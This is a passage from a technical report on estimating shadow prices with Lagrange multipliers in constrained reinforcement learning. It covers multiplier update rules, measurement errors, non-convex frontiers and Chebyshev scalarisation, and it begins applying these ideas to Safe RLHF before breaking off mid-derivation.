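*On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) also finds that a proportional term prevents overshoot, because it lowers the multiplier as the cost approaches the limit. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, report that PID still oscillates and that its settings rarely carry over between tasks. In their tests on two driving tasks with four base algorithms, PID reduced the average violation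 rate during training in seven of the eight combinations compared with the usual update, often modestly. With PPO on the racing-car task, the rate was 81% with the usual update, 72% with PID and 47% with their own method, with standard deviations of around 20 points.

Zhang and colleagues' method estimates the disturbances acting on the cost and cancels them. It also tightens the budget gradually, from the initial cost down to the real limit, so an early $\lambda$ corresponds to a looser budget than the one the developer set. They did not test whether the final $\lambda$ is accurate, and fewer violations during training don't establish that it is.

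*Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) traces some of the instability to default step sizes. Convergence proofs for constrained reinforcement learning usually assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. In three widely used codebases, including OmniSafe and SafePO, the multiplier's default step size is 117 to 167 times the policy's. Baelde treats these ratios as upper bounds, but the defaults still fall in the range where oscillation can occur.

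All three codebases also update the policy using a critic, a network that predicts future cost, but update the multiplier using measured cost. Baelde studies environments that change in a regular cycle, such as advertising auctions over a day, and shows that a mismatch between predicted and measured cost can make the oscillation grow. In a trained agent, a proportional term suppressed most of this growth but left most of the lost return unrecovered. Some movement in $\lambda$ is correct in such an environment, because the shadow price itself changes. For example, a delivery robot gives up more reward per collision avoided when the pavements are crowded.

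The same mismatch can bias the price even when nothing oscillates. The measured cost determines when $\lambda$ stops moving, but the critic determines how strongly each unit of $\lambda$ affects the policy. If the critic underestimates the cost's response to the policy by 20%, $\lambda$ has to be 25% higher to hold the same budget. The delivery robot's log would then show a steady 0.625 when the price is 0.5, and averaging would not correct the error. Baelde notes that using the critic for both updates removes the growing oscillation, but the cost then settles away from the budget by the amount of the critic's bias.

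Inaccurate critics are common early in training. Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, say that such critics make $\lambda$ fluctuate or drift, and propose an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty near the budget $d$. The weight on cost for a given action is then $\lambda + \rho\,(Q_C - d)$, or zero if that is negative, where $Q_C$ is the predicted cost and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logged $\lambda$ is the whole weight only where the predicted cost equals the budget.

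### Discounted costs and episode budgets

Most of this code discounts costs when updating the policy but not when updating $\lambda$. OmniSafe and Stooke and colleagues both update $\lambda$ from the undiscounted total cost of an episode. Their policy updates use the discounted reward and cost that follow each action, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Tetteh and Fleming describe the same difference in the implementations they evaluated. At convergence, the total cost per episode matches the budget, but $\lambda$ is the rate at which discounted return trades against discounted cost.

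Discounting cancels out only if rewards and costs arrive together. Suppose the robot can brake now, losing 1 point, to avoid one collision 100 steps later. Over the whole trip, the price is 1 point per collision. In the policy update, the collision counts for only $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, so the robot is indifferent to braking when $\lambda$ is about 2.7. If instead the robot risks a collision now to earn a point 100 steps later, it is indifferent at $\lambda \approx 0.37$. The logged $\lambda$ can therefore differ by a factor of more than seven between two cases with the same undiscounted price.

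*On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) calls the discounted approximation problematic when the cost constraint is undiscounted, and derives a version based on average cost per step. A developer who keeps the usual algorithm can avoid the problem by computing prices from the undiscounted totals of finished policies. This also removes the dependence on $\beta$, $\sigma_R$ and the phase of the oscillation, but the price then depends on how well the developer has measured the curve.

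### Errors in the curve

No policy can have a higher expected return than the frontier at its own expected cost, so a curve drawn from trained policies is a lower bound on the attainable return, apart from sampling error. The estimated prices can be too high or too low, because each depends on the difference between two returns, and either return may be below the frontier.

Suppose training goes slightly wrong for the delivery robot's moderate policy, so it earns 13 points instead of 16. The cautious and fast policies are unaffected.

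| | True frontier | With weak training at 2 collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Return at a budget of 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Return at a budget of 6, by mixing | 18 | 16.5 |
| Price between 0 and 2 | $(16-10)/2 = 3$ | $(13-10)/2 = 1.5$ |
| Price between 2 and 10 | $(20-16)/8 = 0.5$ | $(20-13)/8 = 0.875$ |

The measured price is half the true price below a budget of 2 and 75% too high above it. A manager who thinks a collision does 700 points of damage should tighten the budget from 6 to 2, since that sacrifices only 500 points per collision avoided, but the measured curve shows a sacrifice of 875, so the manager would stay at 6. A manager who thinks a collision does 2,000 points of damage should stop at 2, because going further sacrifices 3,000 points per collision avoided, but the measured curve shows 1,500, so the manager would go all the way to 0. If the moderate policy had earned less than 12 points,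 a mixture of the cautious and fast policies would have beaten it, and the curve would have shown a price of 1 throughout.

The upper bounds from multipliers described earlier don't protect against this, because they assume perfect training. At a budget of 6, the fast policy gave a bound of 19.2. If weak training had left that policy at 18.5 points instead of 20, the bound would have been 17.7, below the 18 points that are attainable.

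Published results contain errors of this kind and size. On PointGoal1, Tetteh and Fleming's CPO policies earned 2.9 points at a mean cost of 19, and their TRPO-Lagrangian policies earned 25.7 at a cost of 47, which gives a price of 0.81. Replacing the CPO policies with Spoor and colleagues' gradient-updated policies, which earned 22.8 on the same task at a cost of 25.5, gives a price of 0.13. The two studies used different training and evaluation, so neither price is exact, but most of the sixfold difference probably comes from how badly CPO learned the task.

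**Too few seeds.** The error in a price is the difference between the errors in the two returns, divided by the gap in cost. Placing budgets close together therefore magnifies noise, but a wide gap averages over bends in the curve. In Goal, the price of 0.98 from Spoor and colleagues' results has a standard error of about 0.07 with ten seeds per budget, if the reported spread is all between seeds and the costs are exact. With three seeds, it would be about 0.13. Many studies use few seeds. Tetteh and Fleming had one to four training runs behind each of their navigation results, and Stooke and colleagues averaged four.

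An average over seeds also doesn't describe the policy a company deploys. Spoor and colleagues warn that a method with a good average over ten seeds can still produce individual runs that break the limit, so they ask whether practitioners should train to a stricter one.

Choosing the best run after evaluation can overstate the reward at a budget and distort the prices estimated from it. Suppose ten seeds at a budget of 2 all produce policies worth exactly 16 points, and each evaluation has a standard error of 1. The best of the ten measurements will be about 1.5 points too high on average, so a developer who reports only that one reports about 17.5. This error alone raises the price of tightening from 3 to 3.75 and lowers the price of relaxing from 0.5 to 0.31.

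Selecting on low cost is worse when accidents are rare. A policy that averages 2 collisions per 1,000 trips has about a one-in-seven chance of having none in a test of 1,000 trips, if collisions are independent. Among ten such policies, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is about 77%. If that policy is plotted at zero collisions and 16 points, avoiding the last two collisions appears not to lower the return, when it actually lowers it by 6 points a trip. Taking the best return among all policies within a budget, as suggested earlier for repairing dips in a curve, has the same weakness. Choosing the best run is legitimate if training produces policies that really differ in quality, but the developer then has to measure the chosen policy again on new episodes.

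**Smoothing.** A smoothed curve replaces each point with an average of its neighbours, which blurs the places where the price changes. A developer who estimates the slope at 2 collisions from the returns at 1 and 3 gets $(16.5 - 13)/2 = 1.75$, which is the wrong price for both tightening and relaxing the budget. Averaging over time has a similar effect. Spoor and colleagues' points are averages over the last 5% of training, so each combines many slightly different policies. Tetteh and Fleming instead took the final policy, switched off its random exploration and ran it for 100 episodes. This is closer to what a manager wants to know if the deployed system will also run without exploration.

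### A procedure for reporting prices

1. Choose the candidate budget and one on either side before looking at results, and train the same number of seeds at each.
2. Freeze the policies and evaluate them on fresh episodes, as they will run in deployment, using undiscounted totals. Rare events need long tests. For a rate of 2 collisions per 1,000 trips, a standard error of 10% takes about 50,000 trips.
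3. Calculate the price of tightening and the price of relaxing as differences in return divided by differences in measured cost. A run that missed its budget belongs at the cost it incurred.
4. Estimate an interval by resampling seeds. Draw the seeds at each budget again with replacement, keep each seed's return and cost together, and recompute both prices. After several thousand repetitions, report the middle 95%. Three seeds allow only ten different resamples per budget, so the interval will tend to be too narrow. If the developer deploys the best seed, the selection has to be part of every repetition.
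5. Plot every seed as a separate point beside any fitted or smoothed curve.
6. State the algorithm, the rule for updating $\lambda$, the number of training steps and how many runs the developer tried, including discarded ones.
7. Convert the logged $\lambda$ to real units and compare it with the two prices. A value well outside the range between them suggests incomplete training, a biased critic or an effect of discounting.

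Resampling measures how much results vary between seeds, but it can't detect a weakness that all the seeds share. If all ten moderate policies earn 13 points because the algorithm is poor, the interval will be narrow and centred on the wrong price. A practical test is to train the policies at the middle budget for twice as long. If their return rises at the same cost, the estimated price of tightening was too low and the estimated price of relaxing was too high. The policies at the other two budgets then need the same extra training before anyone relies on either price.

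A report entry for the delivery robot might read as follows, with invented intervals: "At 2 collisions per 1,000 trips, tightening the budget loses 3,000 points per collision avoided (95% interval 2,600 to 3,400), and relaxing it gains 500 points per extra collision (420 to 580). We ran PPO-Lagrangian with ten seeds per budget and 35 million steps per seed, and discarded no runs. Training twice as long changed neither price by more than 5%."

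## Non-convex frontiers

Poor training can dent a measured frontier, as may have happened with Hopper, but some frontiers have dents and jumps even when training is perfect. The proof of concavity assumed that the developer could randomise, that the budget limited an average, and that the environment behaved in one known way. If any of these assumptions fails, the frontier may not be concave. A multiplier method still returns a price for every budget, but that price is the slope of a line that the allowed policies may not reach.

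### A robot that follows one policy

Suppose the manager of the delivery fleet requires the robot to follow the same policy on every trip. The engineers also add a detour policy, which avoids the busiest crossing and drives fast elsewhere. It causes 6 collisions per 1,000 trips and earns 17 points. The frontier becomes a staircase:

$$V(d) = \begin{cases} 10 & 0 \le d < 2\\ 16 & 2 \le d < 6\\ 17 & 6 \le d < 10\\ 20 & d \ge 10.\end{cases}$$

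At a budget of 6, the detour is the best policy the robot may use, but it does not have the highest score at any value of $\lambda$. It scores at least as well as the moderate policy only if $17 - 6\lambda \ge 16 - 2\lambda$, which means $\lambda$ is at most 0.25. It scores at least as well as the fast policy only if $17 - 6\lambda \ge 20 - 10\lambda$, which means $\lambda$ is at least 0.75.

The multipliers therefore give the same upper bound as they did without the detour:

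$$D(\lambda) = \max\{10+6\lambda,\; 16+4\lambda,\; 17,\; 20-4\lambda\}.$$

The dual function has its minimum of 18 at $\lambda = 0.5$. The multiplier method therefore gives a value of 18 points, but only 17 are attainable, so the duality gap is 1. An even mixture of the moderate and fast policies would earn 18 points, but the manager has ruled it out.

The price of 0.5 is wrong for both tightening and relaxing.

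| New budget | Change in return implied by $\lambda = 0.5$ | Actual change from 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 | +1.5 | 0 |
| 10 | +2 | +3 |

On a concave frontier, estimates based on the shadow price can err in only one direction, never overstating the loss from tightening the budget or understating the gain from relaxing it. Both errors occur here. The estimated loss from tightening the budget to 2 is twice the actual loss, and the estimated gain from relaxing it to 10 is two-thirds of the actual gain.

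If the manager objects only to randomness, a policy with memory can fill some of the gaps. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond et al., 2025) describes an agent that can either collect a package or deliver one, earning a reward of 3 on a different objective for each. Both actions lead back to the same state, so a deterministic policy without memory must repeat one action forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it earns 30 on one objective and nothing on the other. An agent that remembers its last action can alternate, earning about 15.8 and 14.2. The delivery robot could likewise alternate between moderate and fast trips, averaging 6 collisions and 18 points.

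Some problems with continuous states and actions have no duality gap even when policies must be deterministic, as Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024) prove in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*. The result requires that some policy meets the constraint with room to spare, and that no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after any action. Deterministic policies can then reach every combination of return and constraint cost that randomised ones can. Roughly speaking, the policy can use noise in the state instead of a coin flip. If the robot's starting position varies continuously, the robot could drive fast whenever that position, rounded to the nearest millimetre, is an even number.

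Rozada and colleagues consider the condition on probabilities mild because physical systems are noisy, but it fails in a deterministic simulator, where each state and action lead to exactly one next state. The result also doesn't help a manager who has to choose from four finished policies. And a policy that depends on millimetre differences is effectively random, so a manager who dislikes randomised policies may dislike it too. In problems with finitely many states, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

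### Budgets for the worst episodes

A limit on the average cost allows rare disasters, as in Tetteh and Fleming's example. A developer can instead limit the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which here means the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes. The policy in that example has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten, so its CVaR is 100. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) describes a training method for CVaR that samples a batch of episodes and improves the average of only the worst ones.

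Take two policies whose outcomes never vary. Policy A has a cost of 0 and a return of 0, and policy B has a cost of 10 and a return of 10. If the agent draws B with probability $p$, its average return is $10p$. As long as $p$ is at most 0.1, all the episodes with B fall within the worst tenth, so the CVaR is $10p/0.1 = 100p$. Above that, the worst tenth consists entirely of B episodes and the CVaR is 10. A budget $d$ below 10 therefore limits $p$ to $d/100$, and the frontier is

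$$V(d) = \begin{cases} d/10 & 0 \le d < 10\\ 10 & d \ge 10.\end{cases}$$

The return creeps up towards 1 as the budget approaches 10, then jumps to 10.

The agent may randomise here, but it gains little from it. An even mixture of A and B has a CVaR of 10, although its average cost is 5. The multiplier method still uses the straight line between the two policies. At a budget of 5, it gives an upper bound of 5 points, with $\lambda = 1$. Only half a point is attainable, and the true slope is 0.1, a tenth of the reported shadow price.

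The reason lies in a standard formula for CVaR, which *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies to long-run costs. For the worst 10% of a random cost $C$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}(C) = \min_y\left\{\,y + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-y)\big]}{0.1}\right\}.$$

For any fixed $y$, the expression in braces is linear in the distribution of $C$, so mixing two policies averages it. CVaR is the minimum of this expression over $y$, and a minimum of linear functions is concave, so a mixture's CVaR is at least the average of its parts' CVaRs. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* also proves a local version of this for policies that randomise over actions. Under the paper's conditions, every randomised policy close enough to a locally optimal deterministic one has a higher CVaR.

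A developer can use the same formula to compute the true frontier. With $y$ fixed, the constraint is an ordinary limit on an expected cost, so the frontier for that $y$ is concave. The agent has to track its cost so far, because further cost counts only once the total has passed $y$. In the example, $y = 0$ gives the line $d/10$ up to a budget of 100, while $y = 10$ gives a return of 10 for budgets of at least 10 and has no feasible policy for smaller ones. The true frontier is the higher of these curves at each budget, and the maximum of two concave curves need not be concave. A developer can solve the problem for a grid of values of $y$ and keep the best result at each budget. The multiplier for the best $y$, which is 0.1 at a budget of 5, is then a correct local price.

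Readers can easily confuse averaging costs with mixing policies. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) trained agents to minimise their average cost under a limit on the CVaR of that same cost. Without the limit, the trained policy had a mean cost of 1.177 and a CVaR of 4.464. With it, the mean cost was 1.997 and the CVaR was 2.000, which left part of the limit unused. The paper argues that, because CVaR is convex, some combination of the two policies would use the whole limit and have a lower mean cost.

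That conclusion is right for a random draw between the policies, because the CVaR rises continuously as the riskier policy becomes more likely. But the reason given is wrong, because CVaR is convex when costs are averaged, and a random draw doesn't average them. An even mixture has a mean cost of 1.587 and a CVaR of at least 3.232, the average of the two policies' CVaRs.

Training an intermediate policy worked much better than mixing. Another algorithm in the same comparison reached a mean cost of 1.326 with a CVaR of 2.145, while a mixture of the first two policies with the same mean cost would have a CVaR of at least 4.0. When a budget limits cost in the worst episodes, developers should therefore train policies at intermediate budgets rather than rely on mixing.

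### Worst cases in an uncertain environment

Developers may also be unsure how the environment behaves, and want a policy that meets its budget under every possibility they consider plausible. Robust constrained reinforcement learning scores each policy by its worst-case return and its worst-case constraint cost, but these can assume environment behaviors that cannot both be true.

Wang, Miao and Zou (2022) pointed out in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the weighted sum of two worst-case scores is no longer the score of one combined reward, because each has its own worst case. They also showed that the worst-case visit frequencies of all policies can form a non-convex set. The usual proof of a zero duality gap then fails, but this doesn't prove that there is a gap. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong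 Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues used a two-state example to show that a gap can exist.

We can picture their example as a robot that works on the street and has to visit an inspection bay. It earns 1 point for each step on the street and nothing in the bay. From the street, it can keep working or ask for an inspection. If it asks, the bay is busy with probability $p$ and the robot stays on the street. Otherwise it spends the next step in the bay and then returns. The constraint sets a minimum, $m$, for the discounted number of steps in the bay, so raising $m$ tightens it. The discount factor is 0.5. The developer knows only that $p$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75.

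For earnings, the worst case is a bay that is usually free ($p = 0.25$), because the robot then spends more time off the street. For inspections, the worst case is a bay that is usually busy ($p = 0.75$). If the robot asks for an inspection with probability $x$ at each step on the street, its worst-case return and worst-case inspection time are

$$J_R(x) = \frac{1}{0.5 + 0.1875x}, \qquad J_I(x) = \frac{0.125x}{0.5 + 0.0625x}.$$

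Setting $J_I(x) = m$, solving for $x$ and substituting the result into $J_R$ gives the frontier:

$$V(m) = \frac{3}{1+m} - 1, \qquad 0 \le m \le \tfrac{2}{9}.$$

This curve sags below the straight line between its ends. The multipliers give the line, $2 - \tfrac{27}{11}m$.

| Required inspection time $m$ | Probability of asking $x$ | Attainable return | Upper bound from multipliers | True price |
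|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.00 |
| 1/9 | 0.47 | 1.700 | 1.727 | 2.43 |
| 2/9 | 1 | 1.455 | 1.455 | 2.01 |

At $m = 1/9$, the duality gap is about 0.027, or 1.6% of the return, and no other requirement gives a noticeably larger gap. The error in the price is larger, because the multiplier is 2.45 for every requirement between the two ends, while the true price falls from 3 to 2 as the requirement gets stricter. If the developer knew $p$, return and inspection time would always add up to 2, because every step is on the street or in the bay. The frontier would then be the line $2 - m$, with no duality gap and no error in the price.

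Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap, 21/22, for the same settings with $m = 1$. That figure is invalid, because even a robot that always asks for an inspection gets only 2/9 in the worst case, so no policy meets a requirement of 1. Their formulas also give an attainable return of 0.5 and an upper bound of about −0.45, but an upper bound can't be lower than an attainable return. Their theorem still holds, because the gap at $m = 1/9$ is positive.

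Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove that the gap is zero when some policy strictly satisfies the constraints. Their result is consistent with the inspection example because they allow a different set of policies. Their agent draws one deterministic policy at the start of each episode, and its score is the average of the policies' separate worst-case scores. Under this scoring, choosing between never asking and always asking with equal probability gives a worst-case return of $(2 + 16/11)/2 = 19/11$, about 1.727, and an inspection time of $(0 + 2/9)/2 = 1/9$, which closes the gap in the example.

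In an ordinary constrained problem, randomising at every step can do as well as randomising once at the start. In this example it can't, so the gap depends on when the robot may randomise. Robust problems can also be hard to solve even when the gap is zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that a popular class of methods, which pick the best action state by state, fails for general forms of uncertainty, and they give an efficient algorithm for one form.

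### Choosing a budget on a staircase

If the developer shows the manager only the results of a multiplier sweep, the manager never learns that the detour exists. This doesn't matter if every collision does the same amount of damage, because the detour is then never the best choice. At 500 points of damage per collision, the moderate and fast policies are each worth 15 points per trip after damage, and the detour is worth 14. The fast policy is best if the estimated damage is lower, and the moderate or cautious policy is best if it is higher.

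The situation is different for a manager who has to meet an outside limit, such as a city licence that allows 7 collisions per 1,000 trips. Under that limit the fast policy is illegal, and a manager who doesn't know about the detour will choose the moderate policy and give up a point per trip.

Marginal prices are of little use when the frontier is a staircase. The shadow price is zero along each step. At the edge of a step, its definition gives infinity, because the smallest cut in the budget loses a whole step of return. The manager needs to know that lowering the limit from 6 to anything between 2 and 6 loses 1 point per trip. The jump in the CVaR example is more extreme. The price just below a budget of 10 is 0.1, but tightening the budget from 10 to 9.9 loses 9.01 of the 10 points.

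The reported price can also be positive when part of the budget is unused. At a limit of 9, the robot's best policy is still the detour, which leaves 3 of the permitted collisions per 1,000 trips unused. On a concave frontier, the price would then be zero. Here the multiplier method still gives 0.5, so the manager would wrongly expect a tighter limit to reduce the return, even though lowering the limit from 9 to 6 would not change the return.

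### Finding the policies that multipliers miss

A budget sweep can find the detour, because it looks for the best policy with at most 6 collisions. It needs the right solver, however, since one that only adjusts a multiplier will swing between the moderate and fast policies. One remedy is a quadratic penalty like the one Cheng and colleagues use, applied to the policy's whole constraint cost. The score of a policy becomes

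$$J_R(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\kappa}\Big[\max\big(0,\;\lambda + \kappa\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)^2 - \lambda^2\Big],$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $d = 6$, with $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ both 0.5, the detour scores 17, the moderate policy 16.25 and the fast policy 14.

Ma and colleagues' algorithm, RRPO, uses no multipliers. It reduces any constraint violation larger than a set tolerance, raises the return when it falls below the best level so far, and keeps the best policy that meets the constraints. Its guarantee includes an error that grows with the range of environments considered. RRPO also produces no shadow prices, so the developer has to work out gains and losses directly from the policies.

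**Chebyshev scalarisation.** Another approach is to combine the two objectives differently. Chebyshev scalarisation measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible value on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and judges the policy by the larger result. For the robot, the best possible values are 20 points and 0 collisions, so the algorithm minimises

$$\max\big\{\,w_R\,(20 - J_R(\pi)),\;\; w_C\,J_C(\pi)\,\big\}.$$

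With $w_R = 1$ and $w_C = 0.5$, the detour scores 3, the moderate policy 4, the fast policy 5 and the cautious policy 10. The algorithm picks the policy with the lowest score, so it picks the detour, as it would for any $w_C$ between 0.3 and 0.67. These weights are not prices, and the ordinary linear objective with a weight of 0.5 on collisions would not pick the detour, which scores 14 while the moderate and fast policies tie at 15.

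A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that linear weights can miss some Pareto-optimal deterministic policies, while Chebyshev weights can reach all of them. Chebyshev weights also help when the robot may randomise, because all mixtures of the moderate and fast policies tie at $\lambda = 0.5$, but each has its own Chebyshev weight. For example, $w_C = 1/3$ picks out the even mixture. However, the paper's efficient algorithms work only for randomised policies, and the paper leaves the deterministic case as an open question.

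The advantage can be small in practice. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared both kinds of scalarisation with Pareto Q-learning on Deep Sea Treasure, a small test in which a submarine can fetch a nearby treasure of low value or a distant one of high value. Each step has a cost of 1. Ten routes are Pareto-optimal, and most of them lie in a dent in the frontier. For both kinds of scalarisation, they trained policies with 11 weightings. Pareto Q-learning uses no weights and stores a set of Pareto-optimal outcomes for each state and action. The results are averages over ten trials.

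| Method | Pareto-optimal routes found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev weights | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |

Hypervolume, a common measure of a front's quality, is the size of the region in which every point is worse than some policy the method found. It is misleading for this purpose because a developer could report an excellent score and still hide most of the options. Linear weights found only two of the ten routes but reached 97% of the true front's hypervolume.

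In theory, Chebyshev weights could have produced all ten routes, but eleven weightings may have been too few. The agent also applied the Chebyshev formula to each action. An episode's Chebyshev score isn't the sum of its steps' scores, so choosing the best action at each step may not minimise the episode's score. Shah and Jeewa also saw the agent find routes during training and later lose them, with both linear and Chebyshev weights. On Four-Room, a larger test with three objectives, linear weights produced 12 solutions and Chebyshev weights produced 9. Both may have missed many others, but nobody knows the true front, and Pareto Q-learning couldn't handle the number of states there.

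**Iterated search.** Röpke and colleagues propose a more systematic method, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation or IPRO. Each search looks for a policy that beats a given point on both objectives. For the delivery robot, IPRO would start from the cautious and fast policies and proceed as follows:

1. It looks for a policy with fewer than 10 collisions and more than 10 points, and finds the moderate one.
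2. It looks for fewer than 2 collisions and more than 10 points, and finds nothing.
3. It looks for fewer than 10 collisions and more than 16 points, and finds the detour.
4. It looks for fewer than 6 collisions and more than 16 points, and finds nothing.
5. It looks for fewer than 10 collisions and more than 17 points, and finds nothing, which completes the frontier.

The last failed search also shows that no policy with fewer than 10 collisions earns more than 17 points, so the manager gains nothing by raising the budget from 6 to 9. IPRO also keeps an upper bound on how far any undiscovered policy could lie from the ones it has found. If two objectives each span a range of 10 and the tolerance is 1, it needs at most $10\times10 - 9\times9 = 19$ searches.

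These guarantees require every search to be exact. If a search misses a policy because of poor training, IPRO closes off the region that contains it. IPRO can reopen that region only if a later search returns a policy that contradicts the earlier result.

Röpke and colleagues tested three versions of IPRO with five seeds each. They measured error as the largest distance from an undiscovered Pareto-optimal solution to the nearest one found. On Deep Sea Treasure, the error was zero for two versions and 0.2 for the third, while two methods based on linear weights had errors of 5.2 and 28.6. On Minecart, which has a convex front, the linear methods did slightly better, with errors of 0.42 against 0.54 for the best version of IPRO. IPRO also tended to need more training data than a competitor that learns many policies at once. If a developer has good reason to think the front is convex, IPRO's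 extra searches are probably not worth it.

### Reporting a non-convex frontier

The report should plot each policy the robot can follow as a point, join the points with a staircase, and give the gain or loss for each move between them.

| Move | Points lost per trip | Collisions avoided per 1,000 trips | Points lost per collision avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast to detour | 3 | 4 | 750 |
| Detour to moderate | 1 | 4 | 250 |
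| Moderate to cautious | 6 | 2 | 3,000 |

On a concave frontier, the last column would never fall from one row to the next, but here it falls from 750 to 250. A manager willing to give up 750 points to avoid each of the first four collisions should also be willing to give up 250 points to avoid each of the next four, and has no reason to stop at the detour unless those later collisions matter less.

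The developer can add the hull, the line through the cautious, moderate and fast policies, as a dashed line labeled to say that the robot can reach it only by mixing policies. The height of the hull above the staircase is the return lost by banning mixing. The loss is 1 point per trip at a budget of 6, 2.5 points at a budget of 9, and zero at budgets of 2 and 10. Any multiplier in the report should carry the same label, because it is the slope of the hull.

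The label has to change with the type of budget. A plot of return against CVaR should have no dashed line, since mixing policies doesn't reach the points on it. For worst-case budgets, the label should specify that the robot draws its policy once, at the start of each episode.

### Whether randomising is acceptable

The manager can earn the extra point per trip at a budget of 6 only by accepting a robot that uses the riskiest policy on half of its trips, chosen at random. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, points out that randomising delegates part of the decision to a random-number generator, and asks how anyone would explain this to practitioners in fields such as healthcare. Röpke and colleagues also prefer deterministic policies where safety and interpretability are critical, for example in medical treatment protocols.

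The objection can't be only about the amount of risk. Before the draw, the even mixture and the detour have the same chance of a collision on any trip, 6 in 1,000, and the mixture earns a point more. After the draw, however, the company knows on half of the trips that the robot is following a policy with 10 collisions per 1,000 trips, which would break the limit if every trip used it. After a crash, the company could produce a log of the draw, but the log would contain no reason for sending a fast robot down that particular street.

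How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. If it caps the total harm to people in the city, the mixture complies as fully as the detour does. If it caps the risk each trip imposes on the people it passes, the fast policy exceeds it on every trip, and adding safer trips doesn't change that. The manager should decide which kind of limit it is before seeing how many points the mixture would gain.

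Randomising before each trip also spreads the risk evenly, whereas a fixed rule that always sends fast robots to the same streets concentrates it on the people who live there. But the draws have to be frequent. With one draw per trip, the share of fast trips in 1,000 will usually be within about 3 percentage points of half, which changes the expected number of collisions by at most about 0.25. With one draw per software release, the city would have either 2 or 10 collisions per 1,000 trips until the next release.

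Engineers can often find a better option than choosing between the two policies at random. For example, the robot could drive fast on empty streets and moderately near schools. There would then be a reason for each choice of speed, and the robot may well have fewer collisions than the mixture at the same return. Alternating between the two policies avoids the need for random numbers, but it still exposes some pedestrians to more risk than others for no good reason. If engineers can't find a better policy, the manager can set the budget at 2 or 10, where a single policy already reaches the hull, so randomising would gain nothing.

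## Prices and frontiers for language models

A language model already randomises, because it draws each response from a probability distribution over possible texts. Developers tune it by shifting that distribution towards responses that people prefer. In this report's terms, the prompt is the state, the whole response is a single action, the return is average helpfulness, and the constraint cost is average harmfulness. Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. With that penalty the problem has an exact solution, so a developer can estimate the multiplier before tuning. However, the multiplier then no longer measures how much helpfulness the model loses when developers tighten the harmfulness limit slightly.

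### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought constraints into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Safe RLHF*. In ordinary RLHF, annotators compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Annotators who give one overall judgement have to decide how much harm to accept for a more helpful answer. Dai and colleagues asked for separate rankings of helpfulness and safety. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single ranking.

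Dai and colleagues used these rankings to train a reward model, $r$, and a cost model, $c$. They also had annotators label each response safe or unsafe, and trained $c$ to be positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones. Ideally every response would have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost and adjusted $\lambda$ during training.

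They also ran a multiplier sweep, with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost score. The two lowest weights came at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest at the expense of helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the adjusted $\lambda$. In theory a fixed weight equal to the right $\lambda$ should do as well, so either the sweep didn't include that value or the path of training mattered, as it seemed to in Spoor and colleagues' Button and Push tasks.

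### The optimal policy

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, which is the model before tuning. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(x,y)] \le d.$$

The KL divergence measures drift. For one prompt it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

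and with many prompts the penalty uses the average. The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the tuned model favours responses that the reference model rarely writes. Developers penalise drift because a learned reward is only a proxy for what people want, and a model that pursues the proxy too far often gets worse in reality.

For a fixed $\lambda$, define a policy that reweights the reference model:

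$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z_\lambda(x)}\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y)}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and substituting into the objective gives, for any policy $\pi$ and any one prompt,

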